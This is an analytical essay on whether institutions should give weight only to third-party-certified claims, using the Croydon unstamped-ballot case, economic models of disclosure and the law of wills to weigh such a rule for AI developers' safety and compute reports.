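# Whether only third-party-certified claims should count in verification regimes

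## What it means to count only certified claims

A verification regime is a set of rules for deciding which claims an institution will act on. Some of these rules count a claim only if someone other than the claimant has confirmed it in a set form, so a true claim without that confirmation has no effect. Such rules are old in election law. They are also relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) companies, which report on the safety of their own systems and how they use their computers. The Court of Appeal's decision in *Morgan v Simpson* (1974), an English election dispute, shows how such a rule works.

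On 12 April 1973 Croydon North East elected a member of the Greater London Council. After several recounts the returning officer, the official in charge of the election, announced 10,340 votes for Simpson, the Labour candidate, and 10,329 for Morgan, the Conservative. The returning officer had also rejected 82 ballot papers, 44 of them because they lacked the "official mark", a stamp that polling staff had to put on each paper when handing it out. Staff at 18 polling stations had forgotten to stamp some papers, usually one to three per station and at most seven. The 44 voters had marked their papers and put them in the box like everyone else. Scrutineers found that 31 of them had voted for Morgan and 13 for Simpson. If these votes had counted, Morgan would have won by seven, with 10,360 votes to Simpson's 10,353.

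The parties accepted that the stamps were missing because of the officials' mistakes. Lord Denning, the senior judge, put very little of the fault on the voters. A printed notice at each station told them to check for the mark, but he said he never did so himself. If the votes did not count, he said, the voters were "disfranchised without any real blame attaching to them". The court still did not count the votes. *Legal Challenge to Elections* (2025), the online copy of a research paper for the Law Commission's 2014 consultation on electoral law, explains that the officials' breach of the rule on marking papers did not allow the judges to break a different rule, on which papers may lawfully count. The judges could only ask whether the mistake had changed the result. It had, so they declared the election void, and neither candidate won.

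The 44 papers therefore did not count as votes, but in the same judgment they were decisive evidence that the result was unsound.

Officials regularly rejected a small number of papers on this ground in British elections. Patrick Mayhew, a Home Office minister, told the UK Parliament that officials had rejected 3,282 papers for lacking the mark at the 1979 general election, about five per constituency, and he agreed that this was unfair to the voters. A written answer in the UK Parliament (1995) gave a figure of 2,593 for the 1992 election. Such small numbers seldom change an outcome, but fewer than one paper in 500 was enough to do so in Croydon, as was a batch of 102 unstamped papers in *Gunn v Sharpe*, another case of 1974.

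### Claims, claimants and certifiers

A claim here is a statement that someone, the claimant, makes so that an institution will act on it. A certified-only rule gives a claim no weight unless a separate party, the certifier, has confirmed it.

In Croydon each voter was a claimant, and the polling officer with the stamp was the certifier. Each ballot paper carried a two-part claim, that an official had issued it at this election and that the voter had chosen a particular candidate. The stamp certified only the first part. Under the Electoral Commission's *Dealing with doubtful ballot papers in GB* (2017), a returning officer must reject any paper without the official mark. But a vote is valid if the voter writes "Yes" beside a name or numbers the candidates in order, as long as the intention is clear. A single count can therefore require certification that a paper is genuine while relying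 on uncertified evidence of what the voter meant.

A certifier is a third party if it is neither the claimant nor under the claimant's control. Polling officers clearly qualify, because voters do not hire them and they stamp the ballot paper before the voter marks it, without knowing which candidate will gain. An auditor whom the claimant picks and pays is also a third party, though a less independent one. A company's own testing team is not a third party, even if its members are careful.

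A claim counts if it enters a particular decision with the weight its content would give it. The decision has to be named, because a claim can be excluded from one decision and still be used in another. A certified-only rule for filling a council seat does not stop a judge, a journalist or a defeated candidate from believing what the 44 unstamped papers show.

Two other arrangements are easy to confuse with this rule. One is a duty to be audited, which requires a claimant to let an outsider examine its affairs and usually penalizes refusal. Such a duty doesn't determine how much weight an unaudited statement should get. For example, a law that requires AI developers to undergo audits may still let a regulator rely on what an unaudited developer reports. A certified-only rule can also operate without any duty to be audited, as in the Croydon case, where nobody fined the voters.

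The other is the official certification of an election result. *The Count and Determination of the Result* (2025), a companion paper from the same consultation, explains that the returning officer must declare who has won and publish each candidate's total, together with the number of papers rejected on each ground. The declaration certifies a sum of the papers that officials have already decided to include. The Croydon declaration was accurate in this sense, because it gave the lawful totals and listed the 44 exclusions beneath them.

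### What an uncertified claim can be worth

Giving an uncertified claim no weight is one of several options. The table lists five and shows what each would have done in Croydon. The margins are simple arithmetic on the court's figures. The middle rows are only illustrations, because British law does not split or reverse votes.

| Treatment | What happens to a claim without a certificate | Effect on the 44 papers |
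|---|---|---|
| No weight (the certified-only rule) | The institution ignores it | Simpson wins by 11 |
| Adverse treatment | The institution assumes the worst case for the claimant | Simpson wins by 29, if each paper goes to the rival of the candidate marked on it |
| Discount | It counts for part of its face value | Simpson wins by 2 at half weight |
| Provisional weight until cured | It counts for now and drops out if no certificate arrives by a deadline | Morgan leads by 7 until the deadline; after that, the result depends on which papers officials vouch for |
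| Proof by other means | It counts if other evidence establishes it | Morgan wins by 7, if the evidence establishes all 44 |

If each unstamped paper is discounted to a weight *w* between 0 and 1, Morgan has 10,329 + 31*w* votes and Simpson has 10,340 + 13*w*. Morgan then leads by 18*w* − 11, so she wins if *w* exceeds 11/18, or about 0.61. Nobody would run an election this way, because a ballot paper is either genuine or not, but it is ordinary to rely in part on a laboratory result or a company's report about itself.

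Adverse treatment also looks absurd for ballots, since it would turn a clerk's mistake into a vote for the other side. It makes more sense where the claimant controls the evidence and could gain by withholding it. If an owner cannaccount for a store of dangerous material, an inspector may reasonably presume that some of it has gone to a forbidden use. Adverse treatment is harsher than the certified-only rule, which treats the claimant as if it had said nothing.

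Australian elections allow proof by other means. Ballot papers there generally carry a printed or watermarked official mark and the initials of the official who issued them. Under the Australian Electoral Commission's *Ballot paper formality guidelines* (2023), papers without these are "not necessarily informal" (invalid), and a senior electoral officer decides whether they are valid. In a 1904 High Court of Australia case, counsel for one side argued that initials on the back of the paper were mandatory because they let the presiding officer see that the paper going into the box was the one the voter had received. Opposing counsel replied that the requirement was only a direction to officials, and that initials that made the paper recognisable were enough.

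During the exchange about the 1979 figures, Edmund Marshall, a British MP, suggested a variant to Mayhew in which unmarked papers would count unless their box held more papers than the staff had issued. Officials already had the numbers, since they check the papers in each box against the station's records before counting votes. A surplus would suggest that someone had added papers, and its absence would make that less likely, though someone could still have swapped one paper for another. Mayhew conceded that it could be done but defended the existing procedure as a reasonable safeguard against impersonation.

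The rebuttable presumption is a more formal version of proof by other means. A certified claim is accepted unless someone disproves it, and claimants without a certificate may prove their claims in other ways. Certification therefore spares claimants the work of proof, but a claim can count without it.

### Two kinds of error

Each of these treatments can produce two kinds of error. A wrongful exclusion is a true claim that does not count because it lacks a certificate, as with the 44 Croydon votes. A wrongful acceptance is a false claim that counts, either because it has a certificate or because the rule required none.

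The official mark on a ballot paper exists to prevent wrongful acceptances. *The Count and Determination of the Result* traces it to the Ballot Act 1872, which brought in the secret ballot to make bribery unreliable, since a candidate could pay for a vote but could not see it delivered. The "Tasmanian dodge" was a way round this. A voter smuggled a blank official paper out of the station, the briber filled it in, and the next voter put it in the box and came out with another blank. The rule that voters must show the back of the paper to the presiding officer was aimed at this trick, and unmarked papers were rejected for a similar reason. But the mark could not stop a chain that was already running, because each bought vote arrived on a properly stamped paper.

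Suppose an official has a pile of uncertified claims, some true and some false, and can tell them apart only imperfectly. A more lenient standard lets in more of both, so the right standard depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let *p* be the probability that a given uncertified claim is true, *E* the harm from excluding a true claim and *A* the harm from accepting a false one. The expected harm is (1 − *p*)*A* if the official counts the claim and *pE* if the official ignores it, so counting it is better when *p* is greater than *A*/(*A* + *E*). If accepting a false claim does nine times as much harm as excluding a true one, the claim should count only when it is more than 90% likely to be true.

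The Croydon papers would have met almost any such threshold. Under a certified-only rule, nobody makes the calculation for individual cases, which is both the rule's attraction and its drawback. But *p* also depends on the rule. While unmarked papers are worthless, nobody has a reason to forge them, and nearly all those that turn up will be clerks' mistakes. If they began to count, more of them might be forgeries. The innocence of the 44 papers is therefore weaker evidence for a lenient rule than it first appears.

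British governments faced this choice over the official mark stamped on ballot papers. The Commons Home Affairs Committee recommended in its 1982–83 session that polling staff stop stamping the papers. Ministers kept the mark, according to the 1995 written answer, as a continuing safeguard against counterfeit or illegally acquired papers. They had a published count of rejected papers, but the answer gave no figure for the frauds that the mark might have deterred. The published count also did not separate genuine papers from forged ones, so it could not show how many papers were wrongly rejected.

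For a given quality of certificate, reducing one of the two errors increases the other, but a better certificate can reduce both. After the 1931 election in Springburn, the MP George Hardie complained to the UK Parliament that a man at a polling table could decide who represented more than 32,000 electors by failing to stamp papers properly. The Home Secretary, Sir John Simon, replied that a bill of 1926 would have allowed officials to stamp or print the mark before polling began, but that the government had dropped the proposal because of strong opposition. The *Electoral Administration Act 2006* (2006) redefined the official mark as a security marking that every ballot paper must contain, which a printer can add in advance. Papers without the mark are still not counted, but pre-printing it prevents votes from being lost because a clerk forgot to stamp them.

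### The claims that AI developers make

An AI model is a program that has learned its behaviour from large amounts of data, and the company that builds it usually knows far more about it than outsiders do. Two sorts of claim matter for the certified-only rule. The first rests on safety evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it gives real help to someone planning a cyberattack. Developers report the results in a system card, a document they publish with the model. The second concerns compute, the computation used to train or run models, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. A developer might state that it used less than a certain number of FLOP to train a model, or that the workload, or job, running on a group of chips last month was answering customers' questions rather than training a new system.

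In both cases the developer is the claimant, and the certifier would be an outside evaluator or an inspectorate. A wrongful exclusion would mean that a regulator has to ignore a sound test result, which might delay a harmless model or discourage a developer from testing at all. A wrongful acceptance might put a dangerous model into use. A polling clerk in Croydon can stamp a ballot paper in a second without knowing anything about the voter, but an evaluator needs skilled staff, time and access that only the developer can grant. The number of true claims that a certified-only rule would shut out therefore depends heavily on how many competent certifiers there are and what developers let them see.

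## The case for disregarding whatever is not certified

A defender of the certified-only rule can grant that most uncertified claims are true, because the defence rests on how claimants behave once they know what will count. It holds that unsupported statements from interested parties carry little information, that people with true claims can get certificates, that a fixed rule stops officials from choosing whom to believe, and that steady demand for certificates draws certifiers into the market. Each of these arguments has its own premises, and some of the arguments support a milder rule just as well.

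### Statements that cost nothing

Suppose a claimant knows something that an institution does not, and can say anything about it at no cost and with no later check. Economists call this cheap talk. In Crawford and Sobel's model of it (*Strategic Information Transmission*, 1982), the claimant reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and the message becomes more informative as the two sides' interests move closer together.

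Suppose the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The institution wants to act on the exact number, but the claimant wants it to act on a number 0.1 higher. The institution cannot trust an exact report, because the claimant would always add a little. The claimant can credibly convey only whether the number is above or below 0.3. The institution then acts on 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range. A claimant whose number is exactly 0.3 wants the institution to act on 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so it gains nothing by lying. If the two sides' wishes differ by 0.25 or more, the claimant cannot credibly convey even this much, and the institution learns nothing.

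An uncertified claim is hard to believe when the claimant wants a licence whatever the truth is, because any statement that helped would be just as useful to a claimant with a bad case. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) models a claimant who first decides what to find out. If the claimant can prove nothing, there is always an equilibrium (a stable pattern of behaviour) in which it learns nothing and passes on nothing.

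An institution loses little by ignoring what a claimant says if the claimant risks nothing by saying it, nobody can check it later, and the two sides want different things. Claims backed by liability don't meet the first condition, because a lie may cost the claimant money.

But ignoring a statement is different from treating the thing it describes as worthless. A buyer who disregards a seller's praise still knows roughly what such goods are worth on average. The Croydon papers were credible because of the accepted fact that clerks had forgotten the stamp, not because of anything the voters said. Ignoring a claimant's statement leaves the probability that the claim is true unchanged, and that probability may already be high enough to act on.

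The defender can reply that giving every uncertified item the average value would lower that average, because people with poor items would have a reason to bring in more of them. This is a serious worry where poor items are easy to produce. But it doesn't justify a value of zero unless the holders of good items have another way to show that their items are good, which certificates can provide.

### What silence reveals

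*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theory into models where speakers can say anything and models where they can withhold information but cannot lie, because others can verify what they say. The second kind best supports the certified-only rule.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the idea with boxes of apples. Each box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and the seller knows the number. The seller may print a true statement on the box or leave it blank. If the seller promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that a blank box is empty. The seller therefore does best by printing the exact number.

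The same result can come about in steps, a process economists call unraveling. Suppose the boxes are spread evenly over that range and buyers at first assume a blank box holds the average, 50 apples. Every seller with more than 50 then prints a label. The remaining blank boxes average 25, so sellers with more than 25 print labels too, and so on until only the empty boxes are blank.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached a similar result for a salesman facing a buyer, and he thought the model also suited a firm facing its regulator. The decision-maker adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable. According to Milgrom, this requires that communication cost nothing and that the decision-maker be able to detect when the other side has withheld something.

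If these conditions hold, a certified-only rule wrongs hardly anyone, because people with true claims certify them and those who stay silent have little to certify. Buyers in Grossman's model follow a similar rule. When a seller makes a statement without a warranty, they treat the seller as if he had said nothing.

However, Grossman's buyers are sceptical without any rule. He was asking whether a law must force sellers to disclose, and in his model they disclose voluntarily. A defender of the rule therefore has to argue that real decision-makers are less sceptical than Grossman's buyers, and that a fixed rule can make up for it. This is plausible for a busy official or a member of the public, but less so for a specialist regulator that deals with the same few companies every year.

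Unraveling also depends on everyone knowing that the claimant has evidence to show, because otherwise an honest claimant who has none looks the same as one who is hiding something.

### An illustration with a costly certificate

Certificates usually cost money, and a made-up example shows the effect of the price. Each item has a quality between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The claimant wants the institution to value the item as highly as possible. A perfectly accurate certificate costs *c*, which is at most 0.5.

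If the institution values uncertified items at their average quality, and every claimant above some cut-off *t* buys a certificate, the remaining items average *t*/2. A claimant exactly at the cut-off does equally well with or without a certificate, so *t* − *c* = *t*/2, where *c* is the certificate's cost. This gives *t* = 2*c*. If the institution instead values uncertified items at zero, a certificate is worth buying whenever quality exceeds *c*, so the cut-off falls to *c*.

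The certified-only rule therefore leads claimants whose items have quality between *c* and 2*c* to buy certificates. They hold a share *c* of all items and each certificate costs *c*, so the rule adds *c*² to spending on certificates. Items with quality below *c* remain uncertified, and the rule counts their value as zero. They are also a share *c* of all items and have an average quality of *c*/2, so the loss is *c*²/2. Since all items together are worth 1/2, this loss is a share *c*² of total value.

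| Cost of a certificate | Share of items certified if the rest count at their average | Share certified if the rest count for nothing | Added spending, as a share of all value | Share of all value set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% | 2% | 1% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 75% | 12.5% | 6.25% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 60% | 32% | 16% |

Both losses grow with the square of the certificate's cost, so quadrupling the cost makes each loss sixteen times as large. Every claimant below 2*c* is also worse off than before, including those who now buy a certificate.

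In return, the institution learns the exact quality of the items between *c* and 2*c*, which it would otherwise have grouped with the worst. A buyer of thousands of items who cares only about the total can break even without this knowledge by paying the average. It is more useful to a regulator that must approve or refuse each item separately, because one bad approval may do great harm.

*Truthful Disclosure of Information* (Jovanovic, 1982) studies markets in which disclosure is costly and concludes that sellers already disclose more than is best for society, even when the information has some public value. Jovanovic preferred to subsidise sales without disclosure, which is nearly the reverse of a certified-only rule. But he advised caution because the result seemed to depend on special features of the model, above all the assumption that nobody can misrepresent quality. People usually propose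 certified-only rules because they fear misrepresentation, so his result counts against the rule mainly where lying is already hard.

Economists still disagree about how far unraveling goes when certificates cost something. Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha (2026), in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information*, let people pay to certify how fresh their information is. In their model, if information can be arbitrarily old, any positive cost prevents full disclosure because people with very stale information never find certification worth the cost. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, show that full disclosure can survive a positive cost when extremely bad outcomes are common enough. Others would then infer such a bad result from silence that even claimants with poor results pay to show that theirs are not the worst.

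### Taking the choice away from officials

By the time anyone could dispute the unstamped ballot papers in Croydon, an official with the power to admit them would have known that doing so would elect Morgan. The certified-only rule removed that choice by making the count depend on stamping, which was finished before anyone knew how close the result would be.

This argument assumes that the person counting the claims has, or appears to have, something to gain, and that the certifier does not know whom the certificate will help. Polling clerks meet the second condition, but an evaluator whose client is waiting to launch a product may not. If certifiers are dishonest, the rule only moves favouritism from the counting stage to the certification stage.

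A fixed rule also keeps an institution from undoing its own policy through well-meant concessions. In the illustration above, suppose an institution announces that uncertified items will count for nothing, and claimants above *c* buy certificates. The remaining items have an average quality of *c*/2, so treating them as worthless seems unreasonable. If the institution values them at *c*/2 instead, the next round of claimants will certify only above 1.5*c*. The uncertified items are then better on average, so the institution raises its valuation again and the cut-off rises to 1.75*c*. Each increase is fair to the items being valued, but it gives later claimants less reason to certify, and the cut-off keeps rising towards 2*c*, where the rule no longer has any effect.

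Preusser (2022) studied a general form of this problem in *Costly Evidence and the Value of Commitment*. A funding agency decides whether to approve a regional government's project, and the government can make a costly investment that affects the project's quality. If the agency judges each project on its merits, the government aims for a result just good enough to win approval, and the agency is typically no better off than if it had decided without evidence. The agency can do better by committing in advance to a bar above the project's cost, which means rejecting some projects that deserve approval.

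This result only partly supports the certified-only rule. Earlier work found that such commitments have no value when the quality of proposals is already fixed, so the gain arises only when claimants can still change what they will make claims about. Preusser's best policy also involves sometimes approving projects with poor results, because a government that expects no reward for a failed attempt may not invest at all.

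The main objection to the argument from discretion is that other fixed rules limit officials just as well. Edmund Marshall's proposed check for surplus papers would have left a returning officer no more freedom than the stamp did. The argument therefore supports setting rules in advance, and it favours certificates only where nobody can write a good alternative test beforehand. Such a test is easy to write for ballot boxes but harder for reports from laboratories or companies, because the evidence differs from case to case. For those reports, checking only whether a certificate exists may be the only simple rule available.

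### Creating demand for certifiers

If uncertified claims count for nothing, claimants will pay more for certificates, and higher fees may bring in new certifiers. Suppose that certifiers in the illustration can handle only 60% of the items, and the fee rises until demand matches supply. If uncertified items are still valued at their average, a fee of 0.2 reduces demand to that level. Under the certified-only rule the fee must reach 0.4, so certifiers earn twice as much for the same work.

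However, until new certifiers arrive, the same 60% of items get certificates with or without the rule. The rule doubles the fee and reduces the value of the remaining items to zero, which in this case destroys 16% of all value.

The usual historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing body. James and Chase Malackowski, co-founders of a company that sells AI assurance, recount its origin in an opinion piece in The Korea Times. An insurance investigator opened the laboratory in Chicago in 1894, when electricity was setting buildings on fire and manufacturers insisted their products were safe. Its founding premise was that a manufacturer's assurance about its own product is not evidence. The Malackowskis also describe how the Chicago Board of Trade introduced standard grades for grain, so that buyers could rely on a receipt instead of inspecting every wagonload.

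These examples show that independent testers can appear when people need them, but they are weaker support for the claim that a strict rule has to come first. In the Malackowskis' account, someone finds a way to measure a new technology, then a profession grows up around the measurement, and the market relies on it only afterwards. The Malackowskis have a commercial interest in a larger assurance industry, but the order of events they describe does not support a rule that gives uncertified claims no weight from the start.

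An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires the largest AI developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, although the state has no licence or register for such auditors. Under a certified-only rule, a shortage of auditors would by itself make developers' true statements worthless. The Illinois law would not have this effect, because it requires audits without disregarding uncertified claims. Defenders of a certified-only rule can answer that announcing it well before it takes effect would give certifiers time to prepare.

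### How cheap and accurate certificates must be

The case therefore depends on claimants being able to get certificates at a modest price from certifiers who are usually right. Availability matters most, because a claimant whom no certifier will serve cannot respond to the rule. The effect of the price depends on the square of *c*, and the price has to be small compared with the value of the claim. A fee that is trivial for a large company may be prohibitive for a small one making the same true claim.

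Subsidizing certification for one claimant could leave the institution with fewer certificates from the others. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) considers several parties who can each pay to show evidence to one decision-maker. When disclosure is costly, more disclosure by one party reduces the others' reason to disclose.

The accuracy requirement is stricter than it may seem. Suppose that half of all claims are true, and that a certifier approves 95% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. A certified claim is then about 83% likely to be true, which is below the 90% threshold in the earlier example. To reach that threshold, the certifier could approve no more than about 10% of the false claims.

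*Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (2025) reports a market experiment with groups of two sellers and two buyers. Accurate certificates increased the participants' total earnings before fees, but the fees used up the gain. Inaccurate certificates did not increase earnings even before fees, and left participants worse off after them. Earnings do not capture every benefit, such as a buyer's relief at knowing what they are getting, and the experiment made certificates available without making uncertified goods worthless. The results still suggest that even accurate certification can fail to produce a net financial gain.

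A certificate can be widely used even if it is inaccurate. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing*, explain how ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct can be popular despite being expensive and unreliable. An imprecise rating makes a weak company hard to tell from a better one, while a company with no rating looks like one of the worst. Weak companies therefore have a strong reason to buy the rating. Counting only certified claims would strengthen that reason, so a regulator could mistake high demand for certificates for evidence that the system works.

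*Certification Design with Common Values* (2022) finds that a regulator who wants the market to learn as much as possible prefers a less precise test than a profit-seeking certifier would offer, because more sellers take the less precise test.

### When a fee helps the institution

In the illustration, a higher fee only does harm because each item's quality is fixed and its owner already knows it. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022) change that assumption in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*. Their claimant must first pay to gather evidence and then decide whether to pay a third party to certify the result. The institution is then better off if the certificate costs something. This is probably because a fee makes a marginal result not worth certifying, so the claimant looks for stronger evidence from the start. If the claimant already has the evidence, a higher fee only hurts the institution.

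Escudé reaches a related conclusion in a model where the claimant can investigate for free. The institution learns most when it gives credit only to conclusive proof of the best possible result, because the claimant then has a reason to find out the whole truth. This is a very strict certified-only rule. Where investigation is expensive, it could persuade claimants not to investigate at all, which is the problem that Preusser's occasional approval of poor results is meant to solve.

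In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018) consider sellers who choose their own tests. These sellers tend to choose pass-or-fail certificates, and a planner could get better information and reduce spending on testing by raising the standard for a pass.

These results make the rule more attractive for some claims than for others. A ballot is complete once it is cast, so a more expensive or stricter certificate could not make it more genuine and might exclude valid votes. An AI developer that has not yet decided how thoroughly to test a model can respond to a demanding rule by testing it better, provided the tests are affordable and someone competent is available to certify them.

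## The case for weighing uncertified claims

Under a certified-only rule, an institution ignores information it already has. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational decision-maker can never expect to gain by ignoring free information. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds similar earlier results in an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

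### Why free evidence cannot hurt

A regulator that must approve or refuse a product cannot be worse off, on average, for looking at what the claimant says. Without looking, it has to choose one action for every case. Looking lets it vary its action depending on the claim, and it can still choose the same action every time. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, quotes an earlier version of this point by the statistician Leonard Savage: "the person is free to ignore the observation."

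The proof turns this into an inequality. Let *g*(*k*, *j*) be the expected benefit of action *j* if the regulator observes *k*, multiplied by the probability of observing *k*. Then

Σ*ₖ* max*ⱼ* *g*(*k*, *j*) ≥ max*ⱼ* Σ*ₖ* *g*(*k*, *j*).

The regulator picks the best action after each observation on the left side, and one action for all observations on the right. The left side is larger unless a single action is best whatever the regulator observes.

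Good applied the result to evidence already on file as well as to new experiments. Torsell explains that Good treated looking up a record as a kind of observation, so a decision-maker should use the whole record whenever the cost of consulting it is negligible.

### When a bare claim is informative

Suppose a regulator faces 200 AI developers, half of which have safe models. The law punishes false statements, as some AI statutes now do, so 95 of the safe developers claim to be safe but only 40 of the unsafe ones do. A developer that makes the claim is safe with probability 95/135, or about 70%, up from 50%. For a developer that stays silent, the probability falls to 5/65, or about 8%. If unsafe developers made the claim as often as safe ones, the probability would stay at 50% in both cases.

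The weight a claim deserves depends on how much more often safe developers make it than unsafe ones, here 95 to 40. For the imperfect certifier in the previous section, the ratio was 95 to 20. By this measure, its certificate is twice as strong as the uncertified claim, so the two differ only in degree.

Whether the claim should change the decision depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If approving an unsafe model does 3 units of harm and refusing a safe one does 2, a regulator should approve a model when the probability that it is safe is above 60%. A regulator that ignores all claims refuses every model and does 200 units of harm. One that approves the developers who claim to be safe does 130, with 120 from the 40 unsafe models it approves and 10 from the 5 safe ones it refuses.

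At the 90% threshold used earlier, the claim alone would not change the regulator's decision, but it can when combined with other evidence. Suppose some developers also hand over test logs that safe developers can produce four times as often as unsafe ones, whether or not they claim to be safe. The logs alone put the probability that a developer is safe at 80%, and adding the claim raises it to just over 90%. Under a certified-only rule, the regulator would disregard both the logs and the claim.

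### Evidence that depends on the rule

Good's proof compares looking with not looking while everything else stays the same. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms spells out the assumption that an observation does not affect the thing observed. He shows how it can fail with a film scene in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, makes sure it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up.

Claimants can also react to being observed. Wheeler describes a game by the economist Martin Osborne in which two players each get a payoff of 2 if neither knows the state of the world. If the second player learns the state for free and the first player knows this, the first changes strategy and the second's payoff falls to at most 1.5.

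Defenders of a certified-only rule can therefore accept the theorem and still reject this use of it. The theorem shows that an official should consider the claims already submitted, but the rule affects which claims developers submit. In the example, more unsafe developers will claim to be safe once the claim is enough for approval. With the 3-to-2 ratio of harms, relying on the claim is still better than refusing everyone as long as fewer than about 63 of the 100 unsafe developers make it.

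Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study how much weight to give reports that people can distort. In their model, each report reflects both the quality the institution cares about and the claimant's gaming, which increases with the weight the institution gives to reports. Claimants differ in how well they can game. An institution that adjusts its weight to fit past behaviour might start at 1 and settle at 0.7. Frankel and Kartik show that it should instead commit to a lower weight, such as 0.6, because reduced gaming makes the reports more informative.

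The best weight is still above zero. If quality and skill at gaming are unrelated, the paper's equations give an average squared error proportional to (1 − *w*)² + *kw*⁴, where *w* is the weight and *k* measures how badly gaming distorts the reports. Setting *k* to about 0.87 reproduces the paper's example.

| Weight given to reports | Error, compared with ignoring reports |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
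| 0.6 | 27% |
| 0.7 | 30% |
| 1 | 87% |

In the model, giving uncertified claims a very small weight is always better than ignoring them, because it encourages almost no gaming and still captures some information. This is the best theoretical answer to the objection that the evidence changes with the rule for weighing it, but it has limits. The model assumes that reports contain some truth when nobody has a reason to distort them, which is not so for cheap talk. It also minimises average error, whereas a regulator may care mostly about a few disastrous approvals.

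Preusser's funding agency had to commit in advance to get better projects, but Hancart (2025), in *The (No) Value of Commitment*, gives conditions under which a decision-maker does just as well by judging each case on its merits. In one of his examples, an agent who may or may not be able to certify its productivity also decides whether to improve its skills, and commitment still gains nothing. The agent is willing to improve unless it expects a task it dislikes, so the decision-maker does not need a strict rule to motivate it. In another example commitment helps, but part of the commitment is a promise to treat an agent more leniently if it reveals something unfavourable.

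### Claimants who have nothing to show

The unraveling argument, in which silence is taken as a sign of bad news, assumes that every claimant has evidence to show. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, modeled managers who withhold information that would affect their firm's share price, such as earnings forecasts. Some managers in the model have no information to reveal. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, explains that unraveling fails because these managers cannot prove that they have none.

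Suppose claimants' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and three-quarters of them can prove theirs at no cost. In equilibrium, the institution values silent claimants at 1/3. Claimants who can prove a quality above 1/3 do so, and those with proof of a lower quality hide it. Half of the population is then silent. Half of these silent claimants have no proof, and their average quality is 1/2. The other half are hiding proof, and their average is 1/6. The average across both groups is 1/3, so the institution's valuation is correct.

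In general, if a share *u* of claimants has no proof, silence is worth √*u*/(1 + √*u*). If 4% can't prove their quality, silence is worth 1/6, and this falls toward zero as proof becomes available to everyone. A certified-only rule is therefore nearly accurate where almost anyone can get a certificate, but much less accurate in a new field with few certifiers, where many silent claimants have had no chance to get one.

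An institution can do better if it can check why a certificate is missing. A claimant who shows that every certifier was fully booked no longer looks like someone hiding a bad result. In the example, the institution should value that claimant at 1/2 if certifiers turn people away without regard to quality.

Claimants may also have evidence but show only part of it. Jiang's example is a hedge fund that trades privately before it opens to investors, who do not know when the trading began. The manager can leave out the earliest results but must show all the later ones. Investors discount the record, but it still influences how much they invest. A developer that reports only its latest round of tests creates a similar problem, and the reasonable response is to discount the report.

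### Who should bear the certifier's mistake

Another argument is that it is unfair for a claimant who has done everything required to lose because the certifier forgot something, as happened with the 44 unstamped ballots. This argument applies no matter how much an uncertified claim reveals, but it depends on whether the claimant could reasonably have prevented the omission.

The Croydon voters could have checked their ballot papers, since a notice told them to look for the official mark. However, a claimant is at fault for failing to check only if they knew what to look for and could have had a mistake corrected in time. A voter could have handed an unmarked paper straight back to the clerk, but few people would think to inspect the mark. Each voter also had little reason to, because clerks seldom forgot to mark a paper and one vote rarely decides an election. Relying on voters to catch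 the mistake was therefore poor design, even though each check would have taken only a second.

The argument is weaker for a company whose audit certificate names the wrong version of its product, because the company has staff who can read the certificate and usually has time to ask for a correction. The argument is weaker still for a claimant who never applied for certification, and it does not help one whom a competent certifier examined and refused. A certified-only rule gives all of these claims the same weight, even though a refusal is evidence against a claim and a forgotten stamp is evidence of very little.

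Fairness to the claimant also has to be weighed against fairness to others. A product may still be dangerous when a certifier has made an honest mistake, and the people it might injure are as innocent as the claimant. The argument from fault is therefore strongest where other evidence already shows that the claim is probably true, or where counting a false claim would do little harm.

### Wills without proper witnesses

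Lawyers have argued over these questions in the law of wills for half a century. A will is a claim about what a dead person wanted, and the witnesses to its signing act as certifiers. Courts traditionally applied something close to a certified-only rule. According to *Mistakes and Curative Doctrines*, where a statute required two disinterested witnesses, a court would refuse a will signed by only one, and this strictness often defeated the clear wishes of the person who made the will.

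The American legal theorist Lon Fuller gave a classic defence of legal formalities in *Consideration and Form*, a 1941 article on contracts. He argued that a formality provides evidence that the act took place, makes people stop and think before acting, and channels them into a standard form that courts can easily recognise. In a report on the formalities for wills, the Manitoba Law Reform Commission lists their purposes as evidence, channelling and protection of the testator.

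These functions make a missing certificate more serious than it first appears. A genuine handwritten note may be only a draft, written before the writer had decided. The signing ceremony marks the decision, so without it a court may be unsure whether the person ever made the claim. This concern applies less to factual statements, such as how much compute a training run used, because a ceremony doesn't affect whether they are true.

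In 1975 the legal scholar John Langbein argued that strict compliance went further than these purposes required, because any defect invalidated a will even when there was overwhelming evidence of what the testator wanted. He proposed that courts accept a defective will if it expressed the person's intent and came close enough to the required form to serve the same purposes. He did not expect this to make people careless, since nobody would plan for their heirs to end up in court, and following the formalities would still be the cheapest way to make a will effective.

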